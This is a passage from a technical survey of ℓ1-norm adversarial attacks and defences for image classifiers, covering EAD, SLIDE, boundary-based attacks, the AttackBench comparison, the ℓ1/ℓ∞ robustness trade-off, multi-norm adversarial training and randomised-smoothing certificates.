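Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, instead put the ℓ1 norm into the quantity that the attack minimises. ("Elastic net" is the statisticians' name for a penalty that mixes ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.) For an original image x₀, EAD looks for the valid image x that minimises

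c·f(x) + β·‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

This formula penalizes the size of the change rather than limiting it to a fixed budget. The function f comes from Carlini and Wagner. For a targeted attack, it is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, and it stops falling once the target leads by a chosen margin κ. The weight c sets how much misclassification counts relative to the size of the change, and β sets how much the ℓ1 norm counts. With β = 0, the formula is the same as in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

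Each round of EAD has two parts. The attack first takes a gradient step of size α on the first and third terms. It then treats each coordinate separately. If aᵢ is the change to coordinate i after the gradient step, the shrinkage rule replaces it as follows:

- if aᵢ is greater than β, the new change is aᵢ − β;
- if aᵢ lies between −β and β, the new change is 0;
- if aᵢ is less than −β, the new change is aᵢ + β.

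With β = 0.05, changes of 0.30, −0.12 and 0.04 become 0.25, −0.07 and 0, because each moves toward zero by β and stops if it gets there. A coordinate that would leave the image box is set to 0 or 1. The ℓ1 projection also shrinks the changes by an equal amount, but it subtracts whatever amount makes the total absolute change meet the budget.

The exact zeros come from the kink in the absolute value at zero. The rule sets the new change u to the value that minimises ½(u − a)² + β|u|. Moving u from zero towards a by a tiny amount h lowers the first term by about |a|·h and raises the second by β·h, so the sum falls only if |a| is greater than β. Otherwise, the best u is exactly zero. With a squared penalty βu², the second term would rise by only β·h², which is much less than |a|·h when h is small. The best u would then be a/(1 + 2β), which is zero only if a is zero.

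Standard proximal gradient descent shrinks each entry of the perturbation by α·β after a step of size α, but Chen and colleagues' version, EAD, shrinks it by β whatever the step size. This in effect gives the ℓ1 norm a weight of β/α. Because α starts at 0.01 and decreases, the weight is always at least 100 times the stated β.

The discrepancy affects one of their experiments. Carlini and Wagner had kept images valid by writing each coordinate as (1 + tanh w)/2 and optimising w. Chen and colleagues tried the elastic-net formula with this substitution on MNIST, and raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average ℓ1 norm only from 22.46 to 22.27. With shrinkage, the same increase in β lowered it from 22.63 to 13.56. They blamed the substitution, which works poorly with the ℓ1 norm's kink at zero. But at β = 0.01 the ℓ1 term adds only about 0.2 to a squared ℓ2 term of about 4, so raising β might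 have made little difference even with a perfect optimiser. The shrinkage version effectively used a β of 1 or more.

For the main tests, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives average perturbation norms for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. EAD returned the successful image whose perturbation had the smallest ℓ1 norm. The last column is the squared average ℓ1 norm divided by the squared average ℓ2 norm, so it only roughly estimates the effective support.

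| Images | Attack | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Approximate effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Iterative fast gradient, ℓ1 | 32.9 | 2.61 | 0.59 | 160 |
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 130 |
| MNIST | EAD | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.77 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative fast gradient, ℓ1 | 17.5 | 0.50 | 0.055 | 1,220 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 | 1,210 |
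| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 98 |
| ImageNet | Iterative fast gradient, ℓ1 | 526 | 1.61 | 0.054 | 107,000 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 232 | 0.71 | 0.030 | 108,000 |
| ImageNet | EAD | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 | 655 |

Every attack succeeded on all images except the iterative fast gradient method on ImageNet, which succeeded on 77%. That method was a weak baseline because it is hardly an ℓ1 attack. On CIFAR-10, its ℓ2 version reached a slightly smaller ℓ1 norm (17.1) than its ℓ1 version. Compared with Carlini and Wagner's attack, a more informative baseline, EAD cut the ℓ1 norm by 37% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet, but made larger changes to individual coordinates. Its CIFAR-10 perturbations were still far from the corners of the ℓ1 ball, where only one coordinate changes.

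EAD's images also transferred better than Carlini and Wagner's in one test. Chen and colleagues made both sets of images on an undefended MNIST network and tried them on a second network protected by defensive distillation. With the best margin κ for each attack, nearly 99% of EAD's images and nearly 88% of Carlini and Wagner's fooled the second network.

EAD is slow because it repeats its 1,000 rounds for nine values of c, which takes 9,000 gradient computations per image. This is practical for a final test but not for adversarial training, where the attack has to run on every batch.

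### SLIDE: stepping on the steepest few per cent

Tramèr and Boneh wanted an ℓ1 attack cheap enough for training. Their *Sparse ℓ1 Descent* attack, SLIDE, is PGD with a different step. It starts from r = 0 and repeats the following:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + r.
2. Find the q-th percentile of the absolute slopes |gᵢ|.
3. Set eᵢ to the sign of gᵢ if |gᵢ| is at or above that percentile, and to 0 otherwise.
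4. Divide e by its ℓ1 norm, multiply it by the step size γ and add the result to r.
5. Project r onto the ℓ1 ball.

On a CIFAR-10 image, q = 99% selects about 31 of the 3,072 coordinates and q = 80% selects about 614. The attack also skips any coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points outside that range, because a step there would have no effect.

For example, suppose an image has five coordinates, the budget is 1 and the current perturbation is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.3, 0). The gradient is (4, −3, 2, 1, −0.5), the step size is 0.6 and q is 50%. The median absolute gradient entry is 2, so the first three coordinates are selected and e = (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Its ℓ1 norm is 3, so each selected coordinate moves by 0.2. The perturbation becomes (0.7, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0), whose ℓ1 norm is 1.4. The projection then reduces the absolute value of each non-zero entry by 0.1, which gives (0.6,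 −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0) and brings the ℓ1 norm down to the budget of 1.

Before the projection, this step would raise a linear loss by 0.2 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 1.8. Putting all 0.6 on the first coordinate would raise it by 2.4. SLIDE's immediate gain is a quarter smaller, but it moves three coordinates with one gradient. In general, its gain is γ times the average of the selected slopes, whereas the single-coordinate step gains γ times the largest. A lower q therefore changes more coordinates per step but raises the linear approximation by less.

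Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with single-coordinate PGD and with a Frank-Wolfe attack that Kang and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2019. They ran each attack for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With a suitable q, SLIDE reached a far higher loss than the other two.

SLIDE's results were also close to EAD's. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images after each attack, with an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8). Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. SLIDE used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

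| CIFAR-10 network | SLIDE | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 19.4% | 17.6% |
| Trained against ℓ1 attacks | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Trained on both, using the stronger attack for each image | 63.1% | 63.0% |

On MNIST the gaps were larger, and neither attack was stronger on both networks. SLIDE reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 13.0%, compared with 18.8% for EAD. But EAD was stronger on a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, with equal weight on each, where it reduced accuracy to 62.4%, compared with 66.3% for SLIDE.

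### Why the Frank-Wolfe attack fell behind

Like single-coordinate PGD, a Frank-Wolfe attack on the ℓ1 ball can perturb at most one new coordinate per round, because each round moves the perturbation a fraction γ of the way towards one corner of the ball. This multiplies the existing changes by 1 − γ and adds a change of size γ·ε to that corner's coordinate.

Tramèr and Boneh suspected a second cause, the step sizes, which fall in proportion to 1/k in round k. A textbook schedule of this kind uses γ = 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. With a budget of 1 and a different corner in each of the first three rounds, the perturbation goes through these stages:

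(1, 0, 0) → (1/3, 2/3, 0) → (1/6, 1/3, 1/2)

By round 100, γ is about 0.02, and the attack can cover only 2% of the distance to a corner.

This schedule is harmless when the method is minimising a convex function, because any local minimum is also a global one and small late steps refine the answer. A network's loss can have many separate peaks, so the first few gradients largely decide which peak the attack climbs, and later steps may be too short to leave it. The schedule overweights the early steps in this sense, even though the first corner's share of the budget falls to 1/6 after three rounds and about 0.02% after 100. Tramèr and Boneh offered this explanation as a belief and did not test it by running the same attack with another schedule.

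### The random group size of Maini and colleagues

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter adapted the SLIDE step for their training method. At each step, their attack picks a random whole number k from 5 to 20 and moves the k coordinates with the largest gradients, in absolute value, by α/k each. On CIFAR-10 they used α = 1 with a budget of 12, so a step can move anywhere from 5 coordinates by 0.2 each to 20 coordinates by 0.05 each. Like SLIDE, the attack skips coordinates that cannot move further in the direction that increases the loss, and it ends each step by projecting back onto the ℓ1 ball.

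Changing 5 to 20 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a percentile between about 99.3% and 99.8%, so these steps change fewer coordinates than most of SLIDE's. Maini and colleagues reported that varying k, the number of coordinates changed, reduced the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh had seen on MNIST.

Both attacks use gradients to choose which coordinates to change, so they work poorly when the gradients carry no useful information, however many coordinates they change per step. Each group trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks only and tested it with an ℓ1 budget of 10. Tramèr and Boneh's network kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE, and Maini and colleagues' network kept 61.8% under their own attack. The pointwise attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 15.0% and 5.3%, respectively.

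### Searching for the smallest successful perturbation

EAD belongs to a family of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Several later attacks in this family follow the decision boundary, where the scores of two classes are equal.

The Brendel-Bethge attack (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the network already misclassifies. It then moves along the decision boundary, which it approximates as flat using the gradient, and gets as close to the original image as this approximation allows.

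Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack, FAB (2020), also treats the boundary as flat and looks for the nearest point on it inside the image box. In the ℓ1 norm, it moves the steepest coordinate until it hits the edge of the box, then the next steepest, and so on until it reaches the flattened boundary. Because the box limits how far each coordinate can move, a single step can change more than one. Suppose the score must rise by 2, the slopes are 3, 2.9 and 0.1, and each coordinate has room to move by 0.5. The first coordinate moves by 0.5 and raises the score by 1.5, and the second moves by about 0.17 to supply the remaining 0.5.

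Three attacks from 2021 replaced EAD's repeated runs with adjustments made during the run. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) takes plain gradient steps of controlled length and projects onto a ball that shrinks when the current image fools the network and grows when it does not. ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian method, keeps a penalty for failing to fool the network but updates the penalty's weight in every iteration, so it needs no separate search over c. PDPGD also adjusts its weights during the run and uses a shrinkage step similar to EAD's.

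### Which ℓ1 attacks lead now

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it outperforms other attacks, but these papers often differ in the networks, settings and amounts of computation they use. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same rules. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget had to use some of these passes to find the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

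Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by plotting robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and measuring the area under the curve. They compared this area with that of a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it always matches this best attack, and 0% if it never succeeds within the range of budgets. The table shows average ℓ1 scores over five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. ℓ1-APGD is the adaptive PGD that Croce and Hein published in 2021, and its targeted version tries several wrong classes in turn.

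| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| ℓ1-APGD | 90.9% | 98% |
| FMN | about 90% | below the top five |
| ℓ1-APGD, targeted | 85.4% | 94.8% |
| EAD | about 70% | 90.7% |
| ALMA | about 70% | 92.5% |

PDPGD and ℓ1-APGD are effectively tied for the lead, and PDPGD was about three times faster on ImageNet. The comparison is not wholly independent, since some of its authors had helped create FMN and ALMA, but neither leading attack is theirs. The comparison did not include SLIDE or the attack of Maini and colleagues.

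Some attacks did far worse on individual networks than their averages suggest. ALMA scored 96% or 97% on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, but 17% on the one whose defence obscures its gradients. On that network, the three implementations of FAB scored 2%, 10% and 54%, while PDPGD scored 90%. An evaluator who suspects gradient masking therefore has good reason to run several attacks. Even the highest-scoring attacks missed smaller perturbations that other attacks found.

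Some low scores reflect the software more than the method. The original code for ℓ1-APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%, because ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets. The Brendel-Bethge attack averaged only about 24%. On the undefended network it made hundreds of forward passes but no backward passes, so it apparently never got past the search for a starting image, and the result is weak evidence of how well it follows the boundary.

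*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still counts APGD among the best ℓ1 attacks, and it introduces a version that searches directly for the smallest adversarial perturbation. For each image, this version estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the gap between the scores by the dual norm of the gradient, which for ℓ1 is the largest absolute value in the gradient. If the gap is 2 and this value is 0.5, the search starts with a budget of 4. It then shrinks and expands the budget as FMN does, but takes the same sparse steps as ℓ1-APGD.

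## Why robustness to ℓ∞ attacks does not bring robustness to ℓ1 attacks

A network that resists ℓ∞ attacks can have almost no resistance to ℓ1 attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a ResNet-18, a mid-sized standard image classifier, after adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. At the usual perturbation budgets, it classified 48.1% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks but only 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks. The reason is easiest to see in linear classifiers, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula.

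### How much a linear classifier can lose

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Given a picture of a cat, the attacker wants to lower the score as far as possible. Leaving the image box aside, Hölder's inequality gives the largest drop that an attacker with budget ε can cause:

worst drop = ε · ‖w‖_{p*}

The drop is ε times the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attacker (p* = ∞) and ε times the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker (p* = 1).

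Suppose two classifiers on 100 coordinates both have weight vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 1. One has a weight of 1 on a single coordinate and 0 on the other 99, while the other has a weight of 0.1 on every coordinate.

| Attacker's budget | Drop with one weight of 1 | Drop with a hundred weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ε = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The ℓ2 attacker damages both classifiers equally. The ℓ1 attacker does ten times as much damage to the concentrated classifier as to the spread-out one, and this ratio is reversed for the ℓ∞ attacker.

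No choice of weights avoids this conflict. The sum of the squared weights is never more than the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights. Multiplying the two worst drops therefore gives

(ℓ1 drop) × (ℓ∞ drop) ≥ ε₁ · ε∞ · ‖w‖₂²

with equality when all the non-zero weights have the same size. Both classifiers in the table sit exactly at this minimum, so making either one more robust to one attacker, at the same ℓ2 norm, must make it less robust to the other.

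A compromise is still possible. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 has about 380 equal nonzero weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 12 and an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can each shift its score by about 0.61. Spreading the weights over all 3,072 coordinates at the same ℓ2 norm cuts the ℓ1 shift to 0.22 but raises the ℓ∞ shift to 1.74. The compromise is useful only if the 380 coordinates predict the label well enough to keep most scores more than 0.61 away from zero.

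Adversarial training of a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Statisticians use this penalty because it favours a few large weights, which are the ones an ℓ1 attacker looks for. In a neural network, the gradient with respect to the input plays roughly the same role as the linear classifier's weights, but only near the image where it is computed.

### A task on which no classifier resists both

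Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data there is no useful compromise at all, even for non-linear classifiers. They borrowed an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each input has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, x₁ to x_d, each of which is yη plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1.

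Here η = α/√d for some constant α, so each weak feature becomes less predictive of the label as d grows, but together the weak features can still predict it well. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, and a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

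In the theorem, the ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 2η, here 0.04, and the ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 2. The table shows the accuracy of two simple classifiers for p₀ = 0.95.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.04 | ℓ1 attack, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, while the ℓ∞ attacker can barely move it. The ℓ∞ attacker can move the sum of the weak features by 400, compared with only 2 for the ℓ1 attacker.

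According to the theorem, every classifier has an average error rate of at least 1/2 across the two attacks. A classifier that always answers +1 achieves 1/2, so no classifier can beat it on this measure.

The proof needs only one perturbation from each attacker. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature, which moves their means from yη to −yη. The ℓ1 attacker replaces the strong feature x₀ with −x₀. After the ℓ∞ attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature distributed like that of a +1 input and weak features distributed like those of a −1 input. An input with label −1 has the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack, so a classifier cannot classify more of one kind correctly without misclassifying more of the other.

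To make this exact, let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on inputs of this kind, and b the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Then

accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½(a + 1 − b)

accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½(b + 1 − a)

These add up to 1 for any a and b. Better attacks could only lower the accuracies. Since neither perturbation depends on the classifier, the result also holds for a network of any size with unlimited training data.

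Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument from p = 1 to any p below 2, paired with its dual exponent. In the example above, reversing the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm. Reversing the weak features takes one of size 400 in ℓ1 and 0.04 in ℓ∞, but 18.6 in ℓ1.5 and 0.86 in its dual norm, ℓ3. The contrast shrinks steadily as p rises and disappears at p = 2, because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The argument does not rely on the corners of the ℓ1 ball or the jumps in its steepest-ascent step.

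We can conclude little about photographs from the theorem. Tramèr and Boneh call its distributions much simpler than real data, and do not take them as evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They guess that current networks are vulnerable because the networks learn superficial statistics that resemble these distributions. People can recognise a photograph with four white pixels in it or with faint noise all over, so natural images presumably contain features that survive both.

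Whether a classifier can resist both attacks also depends on their budgets. In a second theorem on the same task, Tramèr and Boneh reduce the ℓ∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η and raise the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3. With α = 2, p₀ of about 0.977 and at least 200 weak features, they construct a non-linear classifier that keeps at least 65% accuracy even if the attacker picks the better of the two attacks for each input.

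### What happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether real networks face the same conflict by training some against one kind of attack and others against several. Their "max" strategy runs every attack on each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all of the results. They used SLIDE as the ℓ1 attack.

On MNIST, the budgets were 10 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, they were 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1 and 4/255 for ℓ∞. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, counting an image as correct only if it withstands every attack tried in that norm. Union accuracy is the share of images that withstand every attack in every norm.

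| Images | Training attacks | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 98.9% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 98.5% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| MNIST | All three, avg | 97.3% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 76.7% | 49.9% |
| MNIST | All three, max | 97.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 71.7% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 90.8% | 66.2% | – | 53.4% | 53.1% |
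| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 16.4% | – | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, avg | 91.1% | 60.8% | – | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, max | 91.2% | 62.5% | – | 65.7% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the conflict is mild. Without a trade-off, one network could match the best single-norm result for each norm and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The best network reached 61.1%, about five points less. On the artificial task, by contrast, no classifier could beat always giving the same answer, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

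The max network's union accuracy is only 1.4 points below its ℓ1 accuracy, so most of the images that withstood one kind of attack also withstood the other. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly. Both jointly trained networks also reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised images for lack of features that resist both attacks.

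### Thresholds that hide the gradient

The MNIST results are much worse, partly because of gradient masking. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. But the boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions, reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%. Gradient masking is also why the pointwise attack was stronger than SLIDE on this network, as described earlier.

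Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the network's first layer, where three filters each had one large weight. These filters act as thresholds on single pixels. One kind computes a multiple of

max(0, x − 0.3)

and the other uses 0.7 in place of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are almost exactly black (0) or white (1). An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where the first filter still gives 0, and can lower a white one only to 0.7, where neither filter switches off. This makes thresholds an excellent defence against that attacker.

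An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, which easily passes both thresholds. But a gradient attack has difficulty choosing the pixels. The filter's output is flat at x = 0, so its gradient is zero there and gives no information about which pixels to change or where the loss will next jump. An attack that tries large changes and checks the results avoids this problem.

Training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together did not remove the thresholds. They provide real robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and also make the gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training fail, so minimizing the training loss does little to remove them. Only gradient-free attacks showed that the network was still vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. Networks trained only on ℓ1 or only on ℓ2 attacks did not learn to block gradient-based attacks this way, although doing so would have lowered their training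 loss.

This kind of masking depends on MNIST's black-and-white pixels at least as much as on the norm. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 52.7% accuracy under the pointwise attack but only 19.4% under SLIDE, so its gradients were useful to an ℓ1 attacker and did not mask its weakness.

### Mixing the two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who, instead of choosing between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ for each image, mixes them, using a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing is no more effective than the stronger attack alone. The drop in score is at most β times the first attack's worst drop plus 1 − β times the second's, and this weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two. For the classifier with a hundred weights of 0.1, the ℓ1 attack lowers the score by 0.1, the ℓ∞ attack by 1, and an even mixture by 0.55.

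Non-linear classifiers don't have this protection. On the artificial task, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3, the attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to shift every weak feature's mean to zero and one third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. The classifier described earlier kept at least 65% accuracy against the two attacks used separately.

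On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks lowered the max network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh consider this no real gain for the attacker and a sign that the network is nearly linear around each image. The drop is not negligible, but it is small compared with the effect of mixing ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts of the image, which lowered the accuracy of a network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%.

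### Training against several norms since 2019

The max strategy runs three attacks independently. Maini and colleagues merged them into one, which they called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each iteration, MSD computes one gradient, tries an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ step from the current perturbation, projects each result onto the ball for its norm, and keeps the one with the highest loss. A single attack can therefore switch between norms from one iteration to the next.

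On MNIST, with the same budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, Maini and colleagues' MSD network reached a union accuracy of 58.4% (65.0% for ℓ1, 67.9% for ℓ2 and 62.7% for ℓ∞). Their version of the max strategy reached 42.1%, but Tramèr and Boneh had measured 52.4% for theirs, so MSD's improvement may be closer to 6 points than 16. The two tests used different attacks and numbers of restarts. Maini and colleagues also found fewer threshold filters in the MSD network, which fits the masking explanation. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of its training runs passed 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the max runs passed 40%.

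On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. But when Croce and Hein later trained the same type of network five times with each method, MSD and max both reached about 44%.

Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, uses either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack for each training batch and no ℓ2 attacks. It relies on a result for linear classifiers that follows from the inequality above. If no perturbation with ℓ1 norm up to 12 or ℓ∞ norm up to 8/255 changes the classifier's decision, then no perturbation with ℓ2 norm up to about 0.61 (above the usual bound of 0.5) changes it either. For neural networks this is a conjecture. An epoch (one pass through the training images) took 160 seconds with E-AT, compared with 306 for MSD and 466 for max.

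E-AT can also quickly add ℓ1 robustness to a model that is already trained. Croce and Hein used it to train the ResNet-18 with 7.7% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks for three more epochs. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose to 48.7%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3% and its clean accuracy from 83.7% to 82.7%. Such brief training could not have worked if ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 excluded ℓ1 robustness in the way the theorem describes.

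Jiang and Singh (2024) designed *RAMP* to lose less of the ℓ∞ robustness. It creates an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ version of each training image and trains on the one with the higher loss, as max does. If the network still classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly, RAMP adds a penalty for differences between its predictions for the two versions. When training from scratch, it also blends in the parts of a training update on unperturbed images that point in a similar direction to the adversarial update.

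The table shows results at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Every row except the last is for a ResNet-18. The rows between the first and last show averages over five training runs from scratch.

| Training | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.7% | 7.7% | 59.8% | 48.1% | 7.7% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 48.6% | 66.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
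| MSD | 81.1% | 49.5% | 65.9% | 44.9% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 53.6% | 67.5% | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 48.3% | 65.8% | 46.0% | 44.6% |
| RAMP, large network, extra data | 90.6% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 54.7% | 53.3% |

RAMP's lead over max is 0.6 points, about the same as the variation between runs. Most of the rise to 53.3% came from a far larger network and extra training data rather than from RAMP, since E-AT reached 51.6% on the same network. Compared with training on ℓ∞ attacks alone, RAMP loses about two points of ℓ∞ accuracy and gains about 40 points of ℓ1 accuracy.

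The norm that most limits union accuracy depends on the budgets. At the usual budgets it is ℓ∞. When Jiang and Singh reduced the ℓ∞ budget to 2/255, ℓ1 became the limiting norm, and RAMP's union accuracy equalled its ℓ1 accuracy of 59.1%. When they instead raised the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, far above the 0.61 from the linear argument, E-AT's union accuracy fell to 25.5%, while RAMP's was 37.1%. On ImageNet, with budgets of 255 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞, their best network had accuracies of 30.0%, 50.2% and 35.7% respectively, and a union accuracy of 29.1%.

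*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, it reached a union accuracy of 18.23%, against 15.21% for MSD, and an ℓ1 accuracy of 28.40%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its union accuracy was 39.65%, against 35.84% for MSD. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and claims the best union accuracy so far at the two altered sets of CIFAR-10 budgets that Jiang and Singh used.

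Networks trained against attacks in a single norm are still vulnerable to attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness tests, examined ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Their accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. Among the four models profiled in detail, those trained on ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

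## Guarantees against ℓ1 attacks, 2019 onwards

The accuracies in the previous section come from running attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proof that, for a given image, no perturbation up to a stated size, the certified radius, changes the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. True robust accuracy at that radius lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

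### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is the main way to certify large networks against ℓ1 attacks. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs any chosen classifier on them and returns the class with the most votes. Two similar images produce similar sets of noisy copies, so their votes cannot differ much.

Suppose the noise adds to each coordinate an independent random number, uniform between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of an image x then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and those of x + δ fill the same cube shifted by δ. Along coordinate i, the two cubes share a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/2λ of their length if |δᵢ| is at most 2λ. The fraction of the volume they share is therefore

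overlap = ∏ᵢ (1 − |δᵢ|/2λ) ≥ 1 − ‖δ‖₁/2λ

The inequality holds because a random point in the first cube falls outside the second only if at least one of its coordinates is out of range, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for each coordinate. The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound.

The underlying classifier gives a noisy copy the same label whichever image it came from, so only copies outside the overlap can change the vote. If class A has a share p_A of the votes, the attack can lower this share by at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ. With two classes, A keeps its majority as long as p_A − ‖δ‖₁/2λ > ½, which gives the certified radius

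R = 2λ(p_A − ½)

The same radius is safe with more classes, since the others can never have more than 1 − p_A between them.

For example, with λ = 3 and p_A = 0.8, the radius is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The attacker can change one colour value from 0 to 1 and another by 0.8, or divide the 1.8 among all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the prediction will still be A. The noise is large, up to three times the difference between black and white.

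By contrast, an ℓ∞ attack that moves every coordinate by 0.1 leaves an overlap of (1 − 0.1/6)³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻²³. Even the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can reduce the overlap to about 10⁻⁷.

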